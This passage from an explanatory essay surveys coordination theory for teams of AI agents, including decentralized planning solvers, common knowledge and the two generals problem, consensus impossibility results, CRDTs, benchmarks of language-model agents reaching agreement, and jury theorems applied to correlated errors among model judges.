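The number of steps remains a problem. With three steps, the twelve members can divide themselves among the plans in about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ ways. Copies of one AI model are interchangeable in this sense only if their situations are also alike. If one copy has access to a database and another doesn't, it matters which copy gets which plan.

### What current solvers can do

Hardness results describe the worst cases, and a method that fails on those may work well on the tasks a team faces. One common method finds the best plan for one agent while holding the others' plans fixed, then does the same for each agent in turn until changing any one agent's plan no longer helps. This replaces the joint problem with a series of single-agent problems, but it can stop at a poor solution, as the two offices did when both had chosen the worse file format.

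*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) presents a method that tries to avoid such traps by initially giving extra weight to high rewards, even unlikely ones. The method changes each plan gradually and reduces the extra weight until it is maximising the ordinary expected reward. In the paper's example, two agents earn 2 if both choose A, earn 6 if both choose B, and lose 10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing A 90% of the time, the ordinary method ends with both choosing A, while the risk-seeking method ends with both choosing B.

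They compared their solver with FB-HSVI, from 2016, and with the solver in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024). In Dec-Tiger, one of the test tasks, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. At each step, each agent can open a door or listen for a clue that only it hears. A ten-step game already has about 10⁹⁷⁶ joint plans. The table shows the total reward each solver achieved.

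| Task | Steps | FB-HSVI | Koops and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots | 2,000 | not reported | 6,154.94 | 6,154.56 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

Sinha and colleagues allowed each agent only two memory states, so it could carry a single yes-or-no fact from one step to the next. These agents came close to the best results on every task except the longer Dec-Tiger games. With four memory states, the result for 100 steps of Dec-Tiger rose to 152.04.

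These results show that the number of plans is a poor guide to difficulty. They are weaker evidence that large teams can plan well, because Dec-Tiger, box pushing and the recycling task each involve only two agents. In box pushing and the Mars rover task, agents with no memory also did well, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers need harder tests. The results also depend on how the researchers set up the search. On 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, six settings of Koops and colleagues' solver gave totals ranging from −198.68 to 170.91. The lowest is about what the pair would get by listening at every step and never opening a door.

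Other solvers handle much larger tasks by restricting the kind of uncertainty. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks in which only the starting state is uncertain, such as robots crossing an area where some paths may be blocked. It introduces test tasks that can grow to millions of states and thousands of possible observations per agent. The number of possible joint histories still grows exponentially, so the solver improves one agent's plan at a time. This guarantees only person-by-person optimality, which means that no agent can improve the joint plan by changing its own part alone.

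For tasks of this size, it is usually impossible to compute the best joint plan and see how much reward the team is losing. But the team can't do better than a single agent that sees all the team's observations, so that agent's best result, or any upper bound on it, limits the team's reward. If a team's plan comes close to that limit, further planning can add little. A large gap is harder to interpret, because it may come from a poor plan or from information that the members can't share in time.

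## Agreeing on shared facts over slow or unreliable links

Members of a team can exchange messages and still fail to share a fact in time for everyone to rely on it. Messages get lost or arrive late, and the sender can't always tell which has happened. Computer scientists have proved that some kinds of agreement are impossible under these conditions, even among processes that cooperate perfectly.

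### The two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a puzzle about two generals whose armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. If both armies attack at once, they win, but an army that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will too.

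General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore needs A to confirm the confirmation, but then A can't tell whether that message arrived.

A proof by induction shows that no number of messages is enough. If no message arrives, B knows of no plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are never enough, but some protocol leads to a joint attack after *k* + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The protocol never lets one general attack alone, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. They would then both attack after only *k* deliveries, which contradicts the assumption. The generals can therefore never attack,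 even if every message arrives.

Both generals already want the same outcome, so replacing them with more loyal ones would change nothing.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that under any correct protocol for the generals, the attack must be common knowledge between them when it happens. Each delivered message adds only one level of this knowledge. After the first message, general B knows general A's plan. After the second, A knows that B knows it, but B doesn't know that A knows this.

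Knowing that others know a fact can matter in practice. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both could already see, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. If the father had told each child in private, Alice would not have known that Bob had heard it, and she could not have concluded anything from his first answer.

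Halpern and Moses showed that when messages may fail to arrive, they cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without them. For example, agents with a shared clock need no messages for it to become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The result also holds if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time.

Two machines can fail to reach common knowledge even when there is a strict limit on message delay. Suppose a message takes either no time or one millisecond, and both machines know this. The sender has to wait a millisecond to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell which delay occurred, so it has to wait a further millisecond to be sure that the sender is sure. Each extra level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another millisecond, so the machines never reach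 common knowledge. This happens because the delay is uncertain. If the message always took exactly one millisecond, its sending would be common knowledge after that millisecond. A time stamp from a perfect shared clock would have the same effect. Real timing is always somewhat imprecise, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither machines nor people can ever gain new common knowledge.

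A group can have common knowledge before its work begins. Halpern and Moses compare the meaning of a red light, which all licensed drivers know, with information that engineers install in processors before connecting them. Copies of one AI model could get shared conventions from training in the same way, if they know they are dealing with copies. Training can't give them common knowledge of anything that happens afterwards.

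### How much certainty a team needs

Most teams can manage with less than common knowledge. For example, the machines in a distributed database can usually record a transaction at slightly different moments without harm, as long as they all record it within a short interval. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state, ε-common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact within ε seconds of one another, everyone learns within such an interval that everyone has done so, and so on. A broadcast that reaches all machines within ε seconds of one another is enough to produce it.

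A team can also accept a small risk of failure instead of seeking certainty. If General A sends five messengers by separate routes and each gets through with probability 0.9, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. A attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if any messenger arrives, so they almost always attack together and win.

Whether people will accept such a risk depends partly on who bears the loss. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes players who cannot coordinate even after many confirmations. In a simplified version, each of two players chooses a safe action, which yields 0, or a risky one. If conditions are good and both take the risk, each gains 1. Otherwise, anyone who takes it loses 2. Conditions are good half the time, and only player 1 observes them. When they are good, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and the two computers then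 confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

If player 2 receives nothing, conditions are probably bad, so player 2 plays safe. If player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message was lost (probability 0.01) or the reply was (probability 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case player 2 plays safe. Taking the risk would therefore earn player 1 at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, so player 1 plays safe too. The same reasoning then applies to player 2 after one confirmation, to player 1 after two messages, and so on, so the players never take the risk, even though 99 messages get through on average when conditions are good.

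Both players would like to take the risk together, but whoever takes it alone bears the whole loss. If they cared only about their total payoff, they could agree beforehand that each will take the risk after learning that conditions are good. In good conditions, this plan would earn them an average total of 1.96 out of a possible 2. Player 1 would follow it without waiting for a reply, because playing safe might leave player 2 taking the risk alone. By the replacement test, most of the loss therefore comes from incentive conflict. The remaining loss is only 0.04, although a team that had not agreed on the plan could still end up always playing safe, since neither player could then raise the total by changing strategy alone.

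Having a mediator inform both players in the same way can also help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), players informed this way can coordinate if few enough messages are lost. With the payoffs above and independent losses, a player who hears from the mediator should take the risk if fewer than a third of messages are lost.

### Consensus when a process may crash

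In distributed computing, consensus is the task of getting separate processes to settle on one value. For example, the machines that hold a bank's records must all save a transaction or all discard it. This is easy if nothing fails. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that a single possible crash can make it impossible to guarantee a decision. Their theorem, known as FLP, assumes that:

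- there are two or more processes, each of which starts with a 0 or a 1 and follows a deterministic program;
- the processes have no synchronized clocks, and there is no limit on how slowly they run or how long messages take;
- every message to a working process eventually arrives, exactly once and without errors;
- at most one process may stop, and the others cannot tell a stopped process from a slow one.

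Under these assumptions, a protocol that allows both 0 and 1 as possible results and ensures that processes never decide differently cannot guarantee that even one process will ever decide.

The proof first shows that some set of starting values leaves the result open. If there were none, every set would always lead to 0 or always lead to 1. Changing a set that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, one process at a time, would then switch the result at some step where only a single process's value changed. But that process might have stopped before sending anything. The others could not then tell the two sets apart, so they would decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction.

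If a process may crash, message delays can keep the result undecided forever. Steps taken by two different processes have the same effect in either order, so if the next delivery were bound to settle the result, the result would have to depend on the order in which a single process takes two steps. But if that process pauses, the others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed, and their decision cannot match both orders. Some sequence of deliveries therefore always leaves the result undecided, even though every message eventually arrives.

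The theorem rules out a guarantee that a consensus algorithm will finish, but an algorithm runs forever without deciding only if badly timed delays never stop. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) goes too far when it takes the theorem to imply that "no consensus algorithm really exists". Fischer and his co-authors said that their result did not make consensus unsolvable in practice, and they suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that finish with probability 1.

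### Majorities and timeouts

Paxos and Raft, two widely used consensus protocols, never let machines settle on different values, but delays can prevent them from reaching a decision. One machine acts as leader and proposes values. A value becomes final once a majority of machines have accepted it. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a later leader that contacts a majority will find any value that is already final.

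If the leader is silent for too long, another machine starts an election. The leader may only be slow, but an unnecessary election delays agreement without producing conflicting decisions. Rival candidates could keep interrupting one another, which is how the indecision in the FLP theorem can arise here. Raft makes long runs of this unlikely by giving the machines random timeouts. Engineers commonly assume partial synchrony, which *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a network in which, after some unknown time, all messages arrive within a fixed delay. After that time, the machines can reach agreement as long as a majority of them are working.

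With five machines and a steady leader, each decision takes four proposals and four replies, or eight messages in total. A group of *n* machines needs 2(*n* − 1) messages, and the leader can announce each decision in the next proposal. Five machines can survive two crashes, and seven can survive three. Electing a leader adds another round of requests and replies.

A large team can send fewer messages by letting only a few members vote. If a thousand copies of an AI model all voted, each decision would take 1,998 messages. If only five voted, kept the official record, and sent each decision to the other 995, it would take 1,003. The five could send even fewer by leaving out copies that don't need to know about a decision.

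### Two records and a broken link

Timeouts and majorities don't help machines that have lost contact with the majority. The CAP theorem concerns data that a system stores on more than one machine, connected by a network that may lose any number of messages. A partition occurs when messages can't pass between two groups of machines. During a partition, a system cannot guarantee both:

- consistency, which means that every reading reflects the latest completed change, as if there were only one record;
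- availability, which means that every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer.

Suppose two offices each keep a record of the same stock, and the link between them fails. The first office sells the last machine and updates its record. A customer then asks the second office whether the machine is available. If the second office answers from its own record, it wrongly says yes. If it waits to hear from the first office, the customer may never get an answer. The second office cannot tell whether a sale has taken place, so no rule avoids both problems.

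*The Computer System Trail* notes that the FLP result assumes messages eventually arrive, whereas the CAP theorem allows them to be lost. Paxos and Raft favour consistency, so machines cut off from the majority cannot make changes. A shop might prefer to keep selling on both sides of a broken link and occasionally apologize to a customer. Shared goals make it easier to agree on this choice in advance, but the team still has to give up either consistency or availability when the link fails.

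### Distance and fast thinkers

Messages take time to arrive even over a link that never fails. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a message takes at least 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 km, and a round trip takes at least 100. If each decision needs a reply before the next can begin, two agents at the ends of the link can make at most ten decisions per second. 1,000 such decisions take at least 100 seconds, however fast the agents think.

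The faster an agent thinks, the more thinking time it loses while waiting for a reply. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person loses as much in a 100-millisecond wait as a person loses in ten seconds. Over a chain of 1,000 decisions that each require such a wait, it loses the equivalent of about 2.8 hours of a person's thinking. It can do other work while it waits, but only work that doesn't depend on the replies.

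Batching decisions helps when they are independent. If each message carries 1,000 of them, the same link can handle 10,000 decisions per second. The chain of dependent decisions still takes 100 seconds, because nobody can write the next proposal until the reply to the previous one arrives.

A team can shorten the chain's delays by moving the voters closer together. If three of five machines are within 50 km of one another, the leader can get a majority in half a millisecond, which allows 2,000 dependent decisions per second. But a power cut that hits all three stops the whole system. Alternatively, one agent could make all 1,000 decisions itself and report the result, as long as it doesn't need anything the distant agent learns along the way.

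For current language models, thinking usually takes much longer than sending messages. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 work on problems together in rounds. On school mathematics, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds per round and the slowest took 15.2. On harder competition problems, the times were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. Different models were slowest in different rounds, so leaving out one slow model would not have eliminated the delays. Ruan and colleagues' system stops a round once enough agents agree and cancels the remaining work. It was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as the systems they compared it with, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5%.

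### Work that needs no agreement

The easiest way to deal with these limits is to give members work that doesn't require them to agree first. Under the CALM theorem, as described in *Keeping CALM* (2019), a program can give consistent results without coordination if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. Non-monotonic programs need some form of coordination while they run, such as waiting for all the reports. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) notes that Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem for asynchronous systems. It also describes a synchronous model in which a network can answer some non-monotonic queries without coordination.

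Suppose ten copies of a model search a program for security faults and post each one they find. A confirmed fault remains a fault whatever the other copies report, so the order in which reports arrive doesn't affect the final list. But whoever declares the program free of faults has to wait for all ten copies to finish, because a single late report could overturn the declaration.

Machines can also avoid agreeing on an order when their updates commute, meaning the result is the same in any order. If one office adds 5 to a count of visitors and another adds 3, both records end up 8 higher whichever update arrives first. Setting a price to 10 and doubling it do not commute, because the price ends at 20 if the doubling comes last and at 10 if the setting comes last. Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, store data so that simultaneous changes always merge into the same result. *CodeCRDT*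 (2025) traces their formal theory to Shapiro and colleagues (2011) and notes that shared document editors already use them.

Records can be identical and still violate a rule. Suppose two departments share a budget of 100 and each spends 60 while the link between them is down. The order of subtractions doesn't matter, so both records will later show −20, but the departments have overspent. They could avoid this by splitting the budget in advance, with 50 for each, but then a department that needs 60 can't spend it, even if the other needs nothing.

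*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applied the CALM theorem to 65 business workflows and found that 48 were monotonic, although nine of these needed their steps to happen in order. The other 17 all involved sharing out something limited, such as money, staff or stock. Ju also used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from an American database of occupations, of which it rated 42% as monotonic.

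To estimate how much coordination is unnecessary, let *f* be the share of tasks that need it and *c* the cost of a coordinated task compared with an uncoordinated one. If an organization coordinates every task, the share of its total cost that it could save is

(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1)/*c*.

In Ju's simulations with language model agents, coordination multiplied token use by 2.3 to 4.4. This gives a possible saving of 42% to 57% for the workflows and 24% to 32% for the occupational tasks. These are upper limits, because real organizations don't coordinate every task equally. The classification also depends on how the work is divided. When Ju tried other reasonable divisions for ten of the workflows, three moved from one class to the other.

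In the same simulations, agents with no coordination produced no valid results on four tasks that required them to share a budget, staff or production capacity. On the six monotonic tasks, they succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the task and model. The failures are unsurprising, since agents that can't see one another's claims have little chance of staying within a common limit unless someone divides it beforehand. Success meant only that the results met set criteria, so coordination might still have made the work faster or better.

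### Language model teams as distributed systems

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents share out work and keep track of it. Teams of up to five agents worked on sets of 20 programming tasks. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In one experiment the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own.

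| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work, and started tasks before completing the ones they depended on. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that they spent less time waiting for slow agents, because fast ones could take over unfinished tasks. The comparison favors advance assignment because the researchers already knew how the tasks depended on one another, which a real coordinator would have to spend time finding out.

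CRDTs can prevent agents from silently overwriting one another's edits, but they don't decide who should do what. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) gave coding agents a shared workspace that merges edits automatically and lets agents claim files, post their status and message everyone. Among models that ran reliably in this set-up, pairs of agents abandoned fewer tasks than single agents. Cho and Lee attribute the benefit to the coordination tools rather than to the merging or the extra agents. The evidence for this is limited. With equal computing budgets, they report only one favourable comparison with agents that worked separately and merged their results.

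In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent started with a whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of those numbers. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen, none was faulty, and every message arrived, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across group sizes, it fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed runs ran out of time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention that some agents might be malicious, and in 59.1% when they did.

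The agents failed because they had no rule for choosing a number and did not reliably find one. They could have succeeded every time by adopting the first agent's number. The FLP theorem doesn't explain these failures, because it doesn't apply when messages arrive on time and no agent crashes. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) shows how much a simple rule can help. With no faulty agents, 15 agents running a small Llama model agreed in 60% to 90% of runs, with ten runs for each setting. They agreed in all ten runs when the system removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before showing them the rest.

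Stronger models do much better at this kind of agreement. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested networks of agents on several classic problems from distributed computing. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Agree on one value | Choose one leader | Form pairs | Choose a different group from each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
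| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The low rates in the tests with Qwen and Llama are therefore poor evidence about more capable models. But even the models that almost always agreed on a value had trouble when neighbours had to make different but compatible choices. The rescue crews faced the same kind of problem when each had to search a different valley.

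In Paxos and Raft, a value stays accepted once a majority of machines have accepted it. Language model agents, however, may change their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round can disappear in the next, as Ruan and colleagues point out. Their system therefore checks that agreement is stable before it accepts an answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the meaning of messages in ordinary language can also drift as agents pass them on, even when no single step contains an obvious error. A protocol can confirm that every agent received the same words, but the agents may still understand them differently.

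## Voting when everyone wants the same outcome

A consensus protocol can get a group to settle on one answer, but that answer may be wrong. Members who all want to know whether a program has a fault may draw different conclusions from the evidence. Combining their opinions by vote takes little communication, since each member needs to send only one word.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. In its simplest form, it assumes that:

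- members have a common aim, and each votes for the answer that seems correct to them;
- votes are independent, so learning that one member is right doesn't change the probability that another is;
- every member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.

For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) · *pᵏ* · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

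where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*. This probability rises with *n* and approaches 1.

| Accuracy of each member | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows why members have to be better than chance. If they are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

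Voting can help even when members differ in accuracy, but large differences can make a simple majority a poor rule. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The group would do better to follow its best member, if it knows who that is.

### Shared mistakes

Members who have never met and who vote in secret can still tend to be right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several shared causes, such as hearing the same witness, using the same concepts or sitting in the same hot room. A misleading witness makes everyone who hears the testimony more likely to err.

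Let *r* be the correlation between one member's being right and another's. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With independent votes, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective size:

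*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, 1,000 voters have an effective size of 4.98. Adding more voters can never raise it above 1/*r*, which is five.

The formula describes the variance of an average, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose 1,001 voters are each right 60% of the time overall. On half of the questions, the evidence is clear and each voter is right 82% of the time. On the other half, the evidence is misleading and each is right 38% of the time. Votes are independent within each kind of question, but their correlation across all questions is about 0.2. The majority gets nearly all the clear questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about half the time, less often than a single voter.

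If the voters judge independently on four questions out of five, and on the fifth all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the correlation is again 0.2. But the majority is right 92% of the time, compared with 68% for five independent voters. All three groups have an effective size of about five, so a group needs to know both how often its members' errors coincide and in what pattern.

The example with misleading evidence illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tension between independence and competence. Votes become independent once we hold their common causes fixed, but some of those causes make most people wrong. One version of the theorem requires only that members be 55% accurate at least as often as they are 45% accurate, 60% at least as often as 40%, and so on. Majority votes in larger groups are then at least as reliable as those in smaller groups,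 but they may never approach certainty. My example doesn't meet this requirement because voters are 38% accurate on some questions and 62% accurate on none.

### Language models that err together

Language models share a lot of training data, so they are likely to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

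Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much such overlap reduces a majority's accuracy. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual accuracies but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

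*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. The table gives the results for 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective size | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
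| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open-weight and six stronger models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the largest effective size was not the most accurate, because it included weaker judges. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the strongest models did much worse, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%. The majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 68.0% accurate, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

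A majority vote can also do worse than its best member when the other members are much weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the shortfall to shared errors, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But the comparison with the best model doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from shared errors and how much from weak voters. Kohli's simulation separates these two causes more clearly.

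Repeated answers from one model are even more correlated than answers from different models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that lead to a vote, which is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. The score correlation averaged about 0.6 for models from different families. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking a majority of three such samples hardly reduced the losses from wrong decisions.

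In their simplest model, even an infinitely large majority errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is 80% accurate, a correlation of 0.6 limits the majority to about 86%, and a correlation of 0.84 limits it to 82%.

Voting among a model's own attempts can still help a lot on some tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. Attempts that go wrong at different steps tend to reach different wrong numbers, so the correct number can win even if fewer than half the attempts find it. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so the correct answer needs more than half the votes. The paper also reports that voting helps less as a model's single attempts become more accurate.

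Giving one model different inputs can make its errors less alike. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used the same model with different examples or stretches of a meeting. They were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Changing the instructions may achieve less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that assigning different reasoning strategies to a model's attempts at competition problems did not help as expected. Copies of a model should therefore gain more from voting when they have seen different evidence.

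Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent voters would almost never all be wrong. Some disagreement is normal in a good panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate will have at least two votes on each side 61% of the time, though their majority is almost always right. If such a panel rarely splits on questions that are not easy, its members may be making the same errors.

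### When a vote against the evidence helps

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members vote sincerely, meaning that each votes as if they alone were deciding. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), showed that this may be irrational even when everyone has the same aim. A vote affects the result only when it breaks a tie, and a tie among the others is evidence about which option is correct.

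Suppose three engineers each test a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. The test raises an alarm on 90% of faulty machines and 40% of sound ones. They vote without discussing their results, and the majority decides. An engineer who considers only their own test should vote "faulty" after an alarm and "sound" otherwise.

The third engineer has just had an alarm, and this vote matters only if exactly one of the other two did. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 2.25, and a silent test divides them by six. With two alarms and one silent test, the odds of a fault are 2.25 × 2.25/6, or 0.84 to 1. The machine is therefore more likely sound than faulty, and the third engineer should vote "sound" despite the alarm.

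| How the engineers vote | Faulty machines judged correctly | Sound machines judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their tests, majority decides | 97% | 65% | 81% |
| One always votes "sound", majority decides | 81% | 84% | 82.5% |
| All always vote "sound", majority decides | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All follow their tests, "faulty" needs three votes | 73% | 94% | 83% |

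If all three engineers act on this reasoning, nobody ever reports a fault. Like the rescue crews, they need a way to give one member a different role. It works even better to change the voting rule so that a verdict of "faulty" requires all three votes. The engineers can then vote according to their tests and do as well as one person who saw every result.

A unanimity rule can also do serious harm, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Suppose each of twelve jurors has evidence that is right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the jurors consider convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally bad. If each votes according to their own evidence and a conviction needs all twelve votes, they acquit 93% of guilty defendants. But a juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven have voted to convict. If those eleven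 followed their evidence, the defendant is almost certainly guilty, and even a juror with evidence of innocence should vote to convict.

If everyone votes to convict regardless of their evidence, however, the votes carry no information. When all the jurors use the same rule and none can gain by changing it, those with evidence of innocence vote to convict 81% of the time. The jury then convicts 63% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. A jury of three would convict only 8% of innocent defendants, so enlarging the jury makes wrongful convictions more common. If twelve jurors voted according to their own evidence and needed only seven votes to convict, they would convict 98% of guilty defendants and 0.4% of innocent ones.

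### What common interests guarantee

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, answered part of this challenge by showing that when everyone has the same payoff, the set of voting strategies with the highest expected payoff is always an equilibrium. If one member could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, so another set would have had a higher expected payoff. The same reasoning shows that every team-optimal set of rules is person-by-person optimal.

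If sincere voting makes a group more accurate than any of its members, some equilibrium must do at least as well. Peleg and Zamir (2010) apply this result to jurors whose information may be correlated in any way, in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*. In the engineers' best plan under majority rule, one of them always votes "sound". This plan is an equilibrium and does better than sincere voting.

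The theorem doesn't ensure that members will find this equilibrium. All three engineers could instead get stuck always voting "sound", because no engineer could then change the outcome by voting differently. The two offices got stuck with the worse file format in a similar way.

The theorem also doesn't make a bad voting rule good. If conviction requires a unanimous vote and the twelve jurors can't discuss the case, their best strategy is for eleven to always vote to convict and the twelfth to follow their own evidence. They are then right 80% of the time, the same as one juror alone. Discussion before the vote could let them pool their evidence, if they mention the facts that matter.

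### Majorities that contradict one another

Groups often have to settle several connected questions, and majority votes on them can give inconsistent answers. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
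| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In one example of the discursive dilemma, three judges are each consistent and all want to apply the law correctly. Yet most of them hold that there was a contract, most hold that the defendant broke it, and most hold that the defendant is not liable.

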